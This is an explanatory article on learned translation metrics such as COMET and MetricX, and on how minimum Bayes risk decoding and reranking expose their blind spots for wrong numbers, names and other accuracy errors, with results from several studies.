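# Blind spots of learned translation metrics exposed by metric-driven decoding

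## How learned metrics score a translation and how decoding maximizes them

A translation metric is a program that scores machine translations so that developers do not need people to judge every output. Developers use metrics to compare two systems, decide whether a new model is fit for release, and choose among several translations of the same sentence. Since about 2020, many of the leading metrics have been neural networks trained to score translations using large collections of human ratings. These learned metrics usually match human judgments better than the older formulas, which count shared words. They also have blind spots, which are types of error they penalize too little or not at all. When a translation system chooses its output by maximizing a learned metric, those errors tend to appear in the output, and researchers have used this effect to find the blind spots.

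### From counting words to learned scores

BLEU was the standard metric for most of the field's history. It counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference, a human translation of the same source text, and lowers the score of translations that are too short. A later metric, chrF, does the same with sequences of characters. Both run from 0 to 100, and anyone can check which matches produced a given score. Both can underrate a good paraphrase, because a sentence has many correct translations and the paraphrase may share few sequences with the reference. They also don't distinguish harmless differences from serious ones. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) point out in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* that replacing a reference word with an antonym lowers BLEU exactly as much as replacing it with a synonym.

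Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues at Microsoft (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, used 2.3 million human judgements of sentences from 4,380 systems to measure how often a metric ranks two systems in the same order as human raters. Over 3,344 pairs of systems, the learned metrics COMET and BLEURT matched the human ranking in 83.4% and 80.0% of cases, compared with 75.6% for chrF and 74.6% for BLEU, which are older metrics. On the 1,717 pairs where the human scores differed significantly, COMET reached 96.5% and BLEU 88.2%. The paper recommends COMET as the main metric and tells researchers to stop using BLEU. It also warns that pretrained networks are black boxes, so their unexpected behaviour is hard to diagnose.

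Those percentages are based on averages over whole test sets. If two systems both get a number wrong once in two hundred sentences, a metric that ignores numbers will still rank them correctly, so a metric can rank systems accurately and still have a serious blind spot.

The lead of learned metrics is also less uniform than it looked in 2021. In the 2025 metrics competition at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, chrF and two metrics not trained on human ratings were best at scoring individual segments (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). The margin was narrow (0.554 for chrF against 0.539 for the 2022 version of COMET, on a measure of ranking accuracy), and the organisers could not fully explain the result, though they mention harder and longer source texts and a wider range of languages. General-purpose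 language models prompted for a score were best at ranking whole systems. Learned metrics nevertheless remain a common yardstick. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, chose two members of the COMET family as baselines, even though their own entry to the next competition prompts a language model.

### The human ratings

The ratings in a learned metric's training data limit how well it can distinguish differences in translation quality. One kind of rating is direct assessment (DA), in which a rater scores a whole translation from 0 to 100. Most of the DA scores from WMT come from raters who are not professional translators.

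Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) annotation takes more work. In the version introduced in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), professional translators mark the errors in a segment by category and severity, and a formula converts these marks into a score. A minor error adds 1 point, a major error adds 5, and a minor punctuation error adds 0.1. A segment too garbled to analyse gets 25. Raters mark at most five errors, so scores run from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). A wrong year in an otherwise flawless sentence would presumably count as one major error and add 5 points. In DA, the penalty depends on whether the rater noticed the wrong year and how much it affected their overall impression.

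The two methods can disagree badly. Freitag and colleagues compared ten sets of English-to-German translations, three of them by humans. The three human translations ranked highest under MQM, but one of them had ranked last in the original WMT ratings. Crowd workers' ratings correlated poorly with MQM in general, and some automatic metrics correlated with it better. Since early learned metrics relied heavily on DA scores, careless rating is one plausible source of their blind spots.

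### COMET step by step

Most of the research on blind spots examines COMET. In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) built the metric around XLM-RoBERTa, a network already trained to fill in hidden words in text from many languages. COMET takes the source, the translation to be scored and the reference as input.

The encoder processes each text separately. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token at every layer of the network. Learned weights then blend the layers, which leaves one vector per token. Averaging over the tokens gives one vector for the entire text. Call the results $s$ for the source, $h$ for the translation (the "hypothesis") and $r$ for the reference. COMET combines them into a single longer vector:

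$$[\,h;\; r;\; h \odot s;\; h \odot r;\; |h-s|;\; |h-r|\,]$$

The semicolons denote concatenation, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the bars take the absolute difference of each pair of entries. Where the translation and reference agree, the entries of $|h-r|$ are close to zero. The source enters only through its products and differences with the translation, because adding $s$ itself barely helped in early tests. A small feed-forward network, the regression layer, then maps the concatenated vector to one number. Training adjusts the regression layer and, in this first version, also the encoder to minimize the mean squared error between that number and the human rating.

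This design reduces each text to one averaged vector before comparing the texts, so no step matches the year in the source with the year in the translation. Two translations that differ in a single digit may produce very similar vectors. The score will separate them only if the encoder preserved the difference and the training data taught the regression layer to use it. Training examples of such differences can be scarce. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) note in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* that the standard WMT data contain too few cases of certain kinds of bad translation, and later developers added artificial ones.

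The early decoding experiments used a successor COMET model with a larger encoder. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) trained it on DA scores and described it in *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task*. On English to German, its Kendall correlation with human preferences between two translations of the same sentence was 0.435, against 0.248 for BLEU. This means that COMET agreed with the human preference in about 72% of comparisons, and BLEU in about 62%. The improvement is large, but COMET still scored the less preferred translation higher in more than a quarter of comparisons.

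### Metrics without a reference, and the main families

The same paper describes a version of COMET that doesn't use a reference. Metrics that take only the source and the translation are called quality estimation (QE) metrics. They are useful when a system translates a new text, because no human translation exists yet to serve as a reference. The loss in accuracy can be small. In the Microsoft comparison, a QE version of COMET agreed with the raters on 83.2% of system pairs, almost as often as COMET with a reference.

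Five metric families recur in the research. The descriptions below draw on Lavie and colleagues, Juraska and colleagues, and, for BLEURT, the paper that introduced it (*BLEURT*, 2020).

| Metric | Input besides the translation | How it works | Better scores are |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | source and reference | one vector per text, then regression on human ratings | higher |
| CometKiwi | source | QE metric that encodes source and translation together | higher |
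| xCOMET | source, reference or both | marks error spans as well as giving a score | higher |
| BLEURT | reference | the language model BERT with further training on human ratings | higher |
| MetricX | source, reference or both | large multilingual model that predicts an MQM-type error score | lower |

Lower MetricX scores are better, unlike those of the other metrics, because MetricX imitates the MQM error count. Scores from earlier versions ranged from 0 to 25, but MetricX-25 scores can exceed 25 on long passages. Early COMET scores have no fixed range, which makes a single score very hard to interpret, according to *An Automatic Evaluation of the WMT22 General Machine Translation Task* (2022). This doesn't affect the choice between candidates, which depends only on the order of their scores.

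### From beam search to minimum Bayes risk decoding

A neural translation system computes a probability for every possible next token, given the source sentence and the tokens generated so far. These probabilities implicitly define a probability for every possible translation. Decoding is the procedure that uses them to produce one translation.

The standard procedure is beam search, which keeps a small number of partial translations, extends each by one token, retains the most probable extensions and repeats until the sentences are complete. It aims to find the most probable translation, though the search is only approximate. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that this aim is doubtful. The most probable output is often an empty string, and widening the search tends to make translations worse. The probability is also spread over a great many translations. When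 they drew 1,000 random translations per sentence, the distinct ones together covered on average between 16.4% and 57.8% of the total probability, depending on the language pair, and far less on text from unfamiliar domains. The most probable translation can therefore be rare and unrepresentative.

Random drawing of this kind, or ancestral sampling, picks each next token by lot according to the model's probabilities until the end-of-sentence symbol comes up. One sample on its own is usually a rougher translation than the result of beam search, but a large set shows the range of what the model considers likely. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses such a set to choose the translation that agrees best with all the others. With COMET as the measure of agreement, Amrhein and Sennrich apply this rule:

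$$c^{*} = \arg\max_{c \in C} \; \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{t \in S} u(x, c, t)$$

Here $x$ is the source sentence, $C$ is the set of candidates, and $S$ is the support, a set of $|S|$ sampled translations. The utility $u$ is the metric. It scores each candidate $c$ against each member $t$ of the support, which serves as a pseudo-reference in place of the usual human reference. The formula averages each candidate's scores over the support, and "arg max" picks the candidate with the highest average, $c^{*}$. With MetricX, one would first reverse the sign of the score.

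Amrhein and Sennrich use the same 100 samples as candidates and as support, which requires up to 10,000 utility scores per sentence. The two sets can differ. In *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Eikema and Aziz, 2021), a run with 1,005 candidates and a support of 100 took 100,500 comparisons and gave better translations than a run with 405 samples in both roles, which took 164,025. The paper also restates the result that MBR decoding selects the most probable translation, which beam search tries to find, if the utility is 1 for identical texts and 0 for all others. A learned metric changes which differences between texts affect the utility, so MBR decoding also overlooks any important differences that the metric overlooks.

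QE reranking is a simpler method for QE metrics. It scores each candidate once against the source, keeps the best-scoring one, and needs no support set.

### An invented example

Suppose a source sentence states that a bridge opened to traffic in 1952, and a translation system samples three translations of it. All texts and scores in this example are invented.

- A: "The bridge was in 1952 for the traffic opened."
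- B: "One has in 1952 opened the bridge for traffic."
- C: "The bridge opened to traffic in 1962."

Of three sampled translations, A and B are clumsy but give the right year, while C reads well but gives the wrong one. Each sample serves as both a candidate and a pseudo-reference. The hypothetical metric deducts only 0.02 when the candidate and the pseudo-reference give different years.

| Candidate | Score against A | Score against B | Score against C | Average |
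|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1952) | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| B (1952) | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| C (1962) | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.94 | **0.86** |

C wins, although two of the three pseudo-references give a different year. C would still lead A by 0.82 to 0.75 if no text were compared with itself.

Whether C wins depends on how much the metric deducts for a mismatched year. If the deduction is $p$ instead of 0.02, the average for C is $(2.62-2p)/3$, because C disagrees about the year with two members of the support. A disagrees with only one, so its average is $(2.42-p)/3$. C stays ahead as long as $p$ is below 0.20. At $p = 0.30$ the averages are 0.71 for A, 0.69 for B and 0.67 for C, so A wins, with the right year. The error can therefore get through even when the metric detects it, as long as the deduction is smaller than what C gains from smoother wording. Decoding with COMET has selected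 a translation of a real sentence that moved an event from 1970 to 1980.

### Why the maximum favours missed errors

The same reasoning holds for any metric that is good but imperfect. Write a candidate's metric score as $M = Q + E$, where $Q$ is the score that a careful human judge would give on the same scale and $E$ is the amount by which the metric overrates the candidate. Decoding selects for high $M$, which favours both high $Q$ and high $E$. The method works because it favours high $Q$, and Amrhein and Sennrich cite a study in which people preferred BLEURT-selected translations to beam search output, provided the underlying model was strong. An error that the metric penalizes properly lowers $M$ and eliminates the candidate, so the errors left in the selected translations are disproportionately ones the metric missed. A larger pool offers more chances of finding a candidate with a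 large $E$.

Averaging over the support evens out accidents in individual pseudo-references, but it does not remove an insensitivity to years, which is present in every comparison. Decoding can select a wrong year only if some candidate contains one, and if all candidates are otherwise equal, even a tiny deduction is enough to reject the candidate with the wrong year.

A metric used to choose a translation is also a poor measure of that translation's quality. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warn that their automatic ranking may favour systems that use MBR decoding or QE reranking. Lavie and colleagues measured the wider effect of tuning systems to metrics. When they excluded every system that might have optimized a metric, in training or otherwise, COMET-22's agreement with human rankings of systems rose from 0.709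 to 0.770. The agreement of chrF, an unlikely target for tuning, hardly changed (0.789 to 0.786). A control metric whose only input is the translation, and which therefore cannot measure accuracy, gained even more than COMET-22, rising from 0.572 to 0.684. These comparisons are only suggestive, because removing systems also changes the test.

Inspecting MBR output is thus an easy way to look for blind spots, but an odd choice can have other causes. Amrhein and Sennrich name two. First, random samples contain errors that seldom occur in the beam search output on which the metrics were trained, so a metric may behave erratically on them. Second, a pseudo-reference is itself a machine translation and may contain errors, whereas COMET was trained with human references. Either condition might lead MBR to choose a translation with a wrong year, and the error would then be weak evidence of how the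 metric scores ordinary output against a human reference.

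## Errors found by reading and counting in MBR output

MBR decoding favours the sample that agrees best with the others. Whether this discards a translation with an odd length, an untranslated passage or a wrong year depends on the utility, which defines agreement. Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, examined which faults MBR removes and which it inherits from the utility. They used only older metrics: BLEU, chrF and METEOR, another metric based on matching words.

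The length of the translations that MBR decoding selected depended on the utility. For Danish to Esperanto, human translations averaged 11.9 tokens and random samples 11.7, but translations selected with BLEU averaged 11.5. With a version of chrF that emphasizes precision (the share of the candidate's character sequences that also occur in the pseudo-reference), the average was only 10.6 tokens, because leaving out doubtful words raises precision. With a version that emphasizes recall (the share of the pseudo-reference's character sequences that the candidate covers), the average was 12.5, because longer candidates cover more. Since the samples had nearly the right length, the deviations must have come from the selection. Müller and Sennrich also tried scoring each pair of texts in both directions and combining the scores, but the output was still too short, at about 11.5 tokens.

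MBR decoding, by contrast, copied source text less often than beam search. Müller and Sennrich mixed untranslated sentences into the training data. When copies made up about 10% of that data, they made up about half of the beam search output but less than 10% of the MBR output. A copy can be the most probable output and still be a minority among the samples, and chrF gives it a low score against every genuine translation. MBR decoding also reduced hallucinations on texts from unfamiliar domains, for the same reason.

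So MBR decoding protects against an error only if few samples contain it and the utility scores those samples as very different from the rest. Müller and Sennrich proposed trying COMET as a utility next, and Amrhein and Sennrich did.

### Two translation systems and four utilities

Amrhein and Sennrich trained two Transformer systems of a standard, fairly small size on about 5.6 million sentence pairs, one for German to English and one for English to German. They drew 100 sample translations for each sentence in the WMT 2021 news test set (1,000 German sentences and 1,002 English ones). Every sentence in the test set has at least two human translations, which can be compared to measure how much two good translations differ. The COMET models under study were not trained on this test set, so the models could not have learned scores for bad translations of the same sentences.

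The four utilities were BLEU, chrF++ (a version of chrF that also counts short word sequences) and two COMET models. The COMET models were wmt20-comet-da, trained on direct assessment scores, and wmt21-comet-mqm, trained to predict MQM scores; they appear below as COMET-DA and COMET-MQM. To save time, Amrhein and Sennrich ran COMET's encoder only once per sample and repeated just the final, much faster steps for each pair.

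In an initial manual comparison of the translations selected with chrF++ and with COMET, several COMET choices contained numbers or names that matched neither the source nor the reference, although most of the samples in the support had them right.

In one case the German source says that a musician named Green left his band in 1970, three years after it was founded. With chrF++, MBR decoding chose "Already three years after the foundation, Green left the band in 1970." With COMET it chose "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980." As in the invented bridge example, the second sentence reads a little better but contains an error. It drops the clumsy "Already" but gives a date ten years too late.

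The other case is an English headline that quotes Algeria's President Tebboune. The German translation selected with chrF++ keeps the name, while the one selected with COMET changes it to "Tebboene". The COMET translation also changes the first name Mahmoud to Mahmud, a normal German spelling. The two translations are otherwise identical in the part of the headline that the paper prints, so no visible improvement offsets the misspelling.

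### Counting numbers and names

Two examples could be accidents, so Amrhein and Sennrich counted such mismatches across the whole test set. They found numbers with regular expressions, which are patterns that match strings of characters such as digits, and compared the numbers in each translation with those in the source. They found names with the entity tagger in the software library spaCy, which marks words that refer to people. English and German need different taggers, which behave differently, so they compared the names in each translation with those in the reference, which is in the same language.

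They express the overlap as an F1 score. Let $P$ be the share of numbers in the translation that also occur in the source, and $R$ the share of numbers in the source that also occur in the translation. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A translation that replaces 1970 with 1980 lowers both shares because it adds one number and omits another. The table gives the scores as percentages.

| Translation | Numbers, German–English | Numbers, English–German | Names, German–English | Names, English–German |
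|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 93.2 | 93.5 | – | – |
| Second human translation | 94.8 | 95.7 | 73.7 | 77.7 |
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| MBR with COMET-DA | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| MBR with COMET-MQM | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |

Even the human translations score below 100, because the program counts legitimate changes as errors, such as "15:00" for "3 pm" or "fifteen" for "15". Only the differences between rows are therefore informative. On numbers, COMET-MQM does far worse than any other utility, while COMET-DA scores less than a point below chrF++ into English but more than four points below it into German. On names, COMET-DA is level with BLEU into English and about eight points below both BLEU and chrF++ into German.

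The gaps could in principle come from paraphrase, if COMET simply favoured translations that write numbers differently. To rule this out, Amrhein and Sennrich checked by hand every number that the program had marked as an error. Roughly 3% of all numbers were false alarms, and this share was similar for all the utilities. The genuine errors differed:

| Utility | Genuine number errors, both directions together |
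|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ | 4.6% |
| COMET-DA | 7.2% |
| COMET-MQM | 16.6% |

With COMET-MQM, about one number in six was wrong. These hand-checked figures are the most reliable in this part of the study, though they may leave out some errors. The program recognizes digits, so it would not flag a translation that turned "drei" into "four". The paper gives no hand-checked rates for names, where the tagger can add noise by overlooking misspelled or unusual names.

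While reading the output, Amrhein and Sennrich also found polarity errors, in which a translation drops or adds a negation, and nonsensical German compound nouns. They call this evidence anecdotal and give no counts, so it suggests what to test next but doesn't show how often COMET overlooks such errors.

### Replacing the pseudo-references with human translations

The newer COMET model did worst, which is surprising because it was trained on the more careful kind of rating. A further experiment explains part of this. Amrhein and Sennrich kept the same samples as candidates but used each metric to choose the one closest to the two human translations, rather than to the pseudo-references, which contain errors. The F1 scores for numbers changed as follows.

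| Metric | German–English, pseudo-references | German–English, human references | English–German, pseudo-references | English–German, human references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 93.9 | 90.8 | 91.4 | 92.1 |
| chrF++ | 91.2 | 91.9 | 93.4 | 93.6 |
| COMET-DA | 90.3 | 90.8 | 89.1 | 88.8 |
| COMET-MQM | 82.4 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 86.0 |

COMET-MQM gains about nine points in each direction. Its distance from chrF++ shrinks from 8.9 points to 0.6 into English, and from 16.3 to 7.6 into German. Much of its poor performance therefore comes from how it handles machine-made pseudo-references, so the 16.6% error rate would be a poor guide to how it works as an ordinary evaluation metric. COMET-DA hardly changes, so noise in the pseudo-references cannot explain its results. Into German, both COMET models still select translations with wrong numbers more often than the older metrics do. Into English they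 are level with BLEU, so this count gives weaker evidence of a blind spot for numbers there. Both models also remain well behind chrF++ on names.

The candidates were still random samples, so their unusual errors remain a possible explanation. The same paper addresses this with a sensitivity analysis that changes single details in good translations.

### From a small system to a strong one

Amrhein and Sennrich acknowledge that they studied one language pair and one metric family, and that their translation system was not state of the art. With the same systems, beam search scored best on numbers of all the decoding methods, so ordinary output contains fewer wrong numbers that COMET could miss. They argue that the weakness still matters, citing a 2021 study by Jun Wang and colleagues in which research models and commercial systems mistranslated numbers even with beam search.

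In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) later repeated the general approach with a much stronger system and newer metrics. They generated 128 samples per sentence with Google's language model Gemini 1.0 Pro. Human raters then marked MQM errors in translations of 400 source segments for each of six language pairs. The baseline was greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token.

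For Chinese to English, MBR selected translations that were more fluent but less accurate than the baseline. Greedy decoding, the baseline, had an average penalty of 0.42 for fluency errors and 1.72 for accuracy errors. The fluency penalty fell to 0.32 with COMET-22 as the utility and 0.28 with MetricX-23, while the accuracy penalty rose to 2.00 and 2.57, respectively. For English to German, accuracy was worse with all five single metrics tested. For English to Hindi, however, MetricX left the accuracy penalty unchanged at 0.32. Across all six language pairs, MetricX raised the accuracy penalty from 0.80 to 0.98.

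Kovacs and colleagues suspect that earlier systems gained from MBR decoding mainly through better fluency and style. A modern language model already writes fluently, so it has less to gain from MBR decoding, and the added inaccuracies matter more. Their ratings don't show whether numbers and names are still a particular problem, because "accuracy" covers mistranslations of every kind. They also used only one rater per segment.

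### Larger pools of candidates

Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues argue in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) that expanding the search makes MBR decoding overfit more, meaning that it raises the utility's score at the expense of other measures of quality. They do show that overfitting occurs. In an English-to-German experiment with 256 candidates, using COMET as the utility raised the COMET score by 8.0 points over a baseline without MBR decoding and lowered BLEU by 0.5.

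However, the experiment does not test the effect of the number of candidates, which stayed at 256. Only the support grew, from 4 pseudo-references to 32 and then 256. Almost every metric improved as the support grew, so a larger support seems to help. With COMET as the utility, for example, BLEU rose from 21.9 to 22.7.

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Quit While You're Ahead*, varied the number of candidates to save computing time. Their method generates eight candidates at a time and stops once the best score has settled, which in the fastest setting can happen after as few as 32 candidates. They compared the results with those from a full pool of 512. The table shows QE reranking with the 2022 version of CometKiwi for three translation models. The last column gives scores from a language model that Chen and colleagues prompted to find MQM errors, and values closer to zero are better.

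| Translation model | CometKiwi, early stop → full pool | chrF++, early stop → full pool | Language model judge, early stop → full pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.807 → 0.822 | 40.7 → 39.6 | −8.10 → −7.91 |
| TranslateGemma | 0.830 → 0.838 | 44.6 → 43.6 | −2.98 → −3.12 |
| Hy-MT2 | 0.829 → 0.837 | 48.8 → 47.7 | −2.03 → −2.37 |

The full pool raises the CometKiwi score every time and lowers chrF++ by about a point. The language model judge agrees with chrF++ for the two specialized translation models, but not for Qwen3, a general-purpose model. With COMET-22 and MBR decoding, Chen and colleagues found almost no such effect, possibly because the support grows with the candidates in this set-up, whereas CometKiwi scores each candidate alone. For Hy-MT2, chrF++ was 49.85 with early stopping and 49.86 with the full pool.

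*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case of overfitting through QE reranking. The study used CometKiwi to select from up to 1,024 translations by Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. From English to Icelandic, a language these models handle badly, chrF++ fell as the pool grew for all but the largest model, while every neural metric rose. The translations of one sentence about the oversight of jails show why. A single sample was garbled Icelandic with a CometKiwi score of 0.30, and the best of 64 was still garbled, at 0.36. The best of 256 contained a long stretch of Chinese and scored 0.41, and the best of 1,024 was almost entirely Chinese and scored 0.80. The Chinese text conveys most of the source, and CometKiwi's input does not specify the target language.

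A falling chrF++ score does not prove that translations got worse. For widely used languages, Tan and colleagues also saw chrF++ decline slightly beyond 16 to 32 candidates, yet human raters clearly preferred translations chosen from the larger pool in English to Japanese, the only pair they judged. On a sample of 50 segments, the average rating of the 7-billion-parameter model's translations rose from 44.7 with one candidate to 67.4 with 1,024.

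The effect of very large pools on MBR decoding with COMET-22 is uncertain. In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) tested pools of up to 1,024 candidates and found that about 60% of sentences had achieved at least 95% of their total gain by 128 candidates. They measured the gains with COMET-22 itself, against human references, and warn that the gains may not carry over to other metrics. For the sentences that kept improving, the extra points could reflect better translation, overfitting or both. So the evidence that larger pools worsen overfitting is good for QE reranking with CometKiwi but thin for MBR decoding.

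### Disagreement between metrics as a guide to reading

Reading thousands of translations to find blind spots is slow. A second metric can narrow the search, since an error that doesn't lower the utility's score may still lower another metric's. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) examined how such disagreements between metrics are distributed over sentences. They compared greedy English-to-Chinese output from a 7-billion-parameter translation model with output from a model ten times larger, whose improvements had nothing to do with using COMET to select the output. They also compared it with output from the same small model using MBR decoding with COMET-22.

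When the larger model replaced the smaller one, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. With MBR decoding, they agreed for about 63%, and in roughly a third of sentences COMET rose while chrF fell. Sentences with no change in chrF gained almost 2 COMET points on average. The sentences where COMET rises and chrF falls are the natural ones to read first, starting with the largest differences. Amrhein and Sennrich similarly compared COMET's choices with those of chrF++.

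The second metric should be a different kind of metric from the utility. Pombal and colleagues found that MBR decoding with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores relative to chrF, though less than decoding with COMET did. Metrics trained on similar data with similar networks can share a blind spot and give the same bad translation a high score.

Disagreement between learned metrics sometimes reveals a mistranslation. Kovacs and colleagues give the example of a Chinese customer who phones to ask whether an order has shipped. The seller answers that it hasn't, but that it can go out in the afternoon. MBR decoding with either MetricX or xCOMET chose a translation in which the seller does not have the item in stock. MetricX gave this translation an error score of 0.26, against 0.66 for the greedy translation, which has the meaning right. COMET-22 scored it below the greedy translation (0.68 against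 0.74), as did CometKiwi (0.70 against 0.83). Their disagreement with MetricX would have flagged the sentence for review, but a person would still have had to read it, because COMET-22 also gave 0.68 to another translation in which the human rater found no errors.

String metrics such as chrF raise many false alarms of this sort, because a good paraphrase lowers their scores too. They can also miss the errors that Amrhein and Sennrich found. Changing 1970 to 1980 alters one character, which barely affects the chrF score of a long sentence. For numbers, comparing the digits in source and translation directly works better, with a person checking cases like "3 pm" and "15:00".

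## How far the score moves when one detail changes

The candidates in an MBR pool differ in many ways at once, so a wrong year in the output doesn't show how much that error lowered the utility score. After counting wrong numbers and names, Amrhein and Sennrich measured this effect directly by changing a single detail in a good translation and recording how far its score fell. They call this an MBR-based sensitivity analysis.

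### One digit, one letter, one word

They started from the human reference for each sentence of the same WMT 2021 test set. To make each altered version, they added a digit to a number at a random position, deleted a digit, replaced a digit, or replaced the whole number with another. They made the same four kinds of change to names and, for comparison, to random nouns, using letters instead of digits. They then scored every version as a candidate against the same 100 samples as before.

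Because the support $S$ stays fixed, the sensitivity to a change is the difference between two MBR scores:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{t \in S} \big[\, u(x, c', t) - u(x, c, t) \,\big]$$

Here $c$ is the intact translation, $c'$ is the altered one, and the other symbols are as in the MBR rule. A negative value means the error lowered the score. The analysis covers COMET-DA (wmt20-comet-da), which COMET's developers recommended at the time, but not COMET-MQM, the model that let through the most number errors.

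| Change | Numbers, German–English | Names, German–English | Nouns, German–English | Numbers, English–German | Names, English–German | Nouns, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One character added | −0.047 | −0.054 | −0.255 | −0.024 | −0.053 | −0.160 |
| One character deleted | −0.048 | −0.044 | −0.214 | −0.037 | −0.044 | −0.113 |
| One character replaced | −0.024 | −0.056 | −0.270 | −0.011 | −0.064 | −0.180 |
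| Whole item replaced | −0.064 | −0.122 | −0.320 | −0.040 | −0.103 | −0.347 |

Averaged over all eight cases, an error in a number lowers the score by 0.037, an error in a name by 0.068 and an error in a noun by 0.232. The smallest drop, 0.011, comes from replacing one digit in a German translation, an error like writing 1980 for 1970.

The first three rows don't compare nouns and numbers quite fairly, because a noun with a wrong letter is usually not a word, while a number with a wrong digit is still a valid number. The last row is a fairer comparison. There, a different noun lowers the score five times as much as a different number in translation into English, and almost nine times as much in translation into German. Part of the remaining gap may reflect plausibility, since a random noun can still make a sentence absurd and a random number seldom does. But plausible errors are more dangerous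 for a reader who can't check the source.

Three control candidates show that COMET-DA does react to large differences. An unrelated sentence scored 1.277 below the reference into English and 1.560 below it into German. An untranslated copy of the source scored 0.593 below the reference into English and 1.449 below it into German. A second human translation scored almost the same as the reference on average, 0.022 above it into English and 0.014 below it into German.

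The older metrics spread their penalties differently. The table shows averages over both directions, with BLEU and chrF++ on their usual 0–100 scale. Only the last column can be compared across metrics.

| Utility | Numbers | Names | Nouns | Numbers as a share of nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-DA | −0.037 | −0.068 | −0.232 | 16% |
| BLEU | −1.69 | −1.70 | −1.05 | 161% |
| chrF++ | −1.32 | −2.31 | −1.41 | 94% |

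Amrhein and Sennrich suggest a reason for the high shares of BLEU and chrF++. A noun often has several acceptable translations, and if a pseudo-reference uses a different noun from the candidate, damaging the candidate's noun loses no matches. But a number is usually the same across pseudo-references, so damaging it loses matches with nearly all of them. String metrics thus penalize wrong numbers fairly heavily, even though they don't model what a number means.

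### When wording outweighs the error

The second human translation scored above the reference on some sentences and below it on others, so the average difference is near zero. The average absolute difference, however, is 0.111. Two good translations of the same sentence therefore typically differ in score by three times the drop caused by a wrong number.

By a rough calculation, a good translation with a wrong number would score higher than another good translation without the error in about 40% of pairs, compared with 50% if number errors did not affect the score. The figure is 31% for an error in a name and 5% for an error in a noun. The calculation assumes that the score difference due to wording is normally distributed with mean zero and an average absolute value of 0.111, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.139. The translation with the wrong number then scores higher whenever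 its wording adds more than 0.037 relative to the other's.

This calculation assumes a normal distribution for illustration, and the 0.111 comes from human translations. Random samples vary more in quality than human translations, so differences unrelated to the number are probably larger in a real pool. The calculation also considers only two candidates, while a real pool may contain many with the right number. Still, it roughly estimates the size of the effect in the bridge example, where smoother wording outweighed a wrong year.

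### The same changes scored against human references

To test whether noisy pseudo-references cause the low deductions, Amrhein and Sennrich repeated the analysis with the two human translations as the support. This time they altered the beam search output instead of the reference, so the set-up resembled ordinary evaluation.

With human references, the kind COMET-DA was designed for, the average deductions rose to 0.068 for numbers, 0.123 for names and 0.360 for nouns. COMET-DA is thus more sensitive with these references, but the deduction for a wrong number was still only 19% of that for a wrong noun, compared with 16% before. Noisy pseudo-references therefore explain part of the low deduction for numbers but almost none of the imbalance between numbers and nouns. The F1 counts for COMET-DA support this conclusion, as they hardly changed with human references.

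This second analysis has no counterpart to the 0.111 figure because both human translations were already in the support, so it can't show whether wording outweighs a wrong number as easily in ordinary evaluation as in MBR decoding.

### A test that COMET passed

An earlier experiment seems to contradict these results. Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2021), in *Results of the WMT21 Metrics Shared Task*, took two human translations of Chinese news, used one as the reference and altered the other. In one example, "Around 65 people work at the plant" became "Around 400 people work at the plant". A metric passed if it scored the intact version higher. The organisers summarized the results as

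$$\tau = \frac{\text{passes} - \text{failures}}{\text{passes} + \text{failures}}$$

which is 1 for a metric that always passes and 0 for one that guesses.

On altered numbers, COMET-MQM reached 0.993, meaning it scored the translation with the right number higher in 99.65% of the pairs. Sentence-level BLEU reached 0.715 (86%) and chrF 0.899 (95%). By this measure COMET-MQM handles numbers better than either string metric, yet MBR decoding with COMET-MQM got about one number in six wrong.

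Both results can hold because the test checks only which version scores higher. The two versions are otherwise identical, so a metric passes even if it deducts only a tiny amount for the error. The size of the deduction matters in a real pool, which, as Amrhein and Sennrich point out, seldom contains a perfect translation next to a copy with one error. Their analysis is consistent with the test, since every kind of number error lowered the average score, though not by much.

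The WMT21 test was also easier because it used human translations on both sides and swapped whole numbers, which lowers the score more than a single wrong digit does. It covered only Chinese to English, so it did not test translation into German, where the deductions for numbers were smallest.

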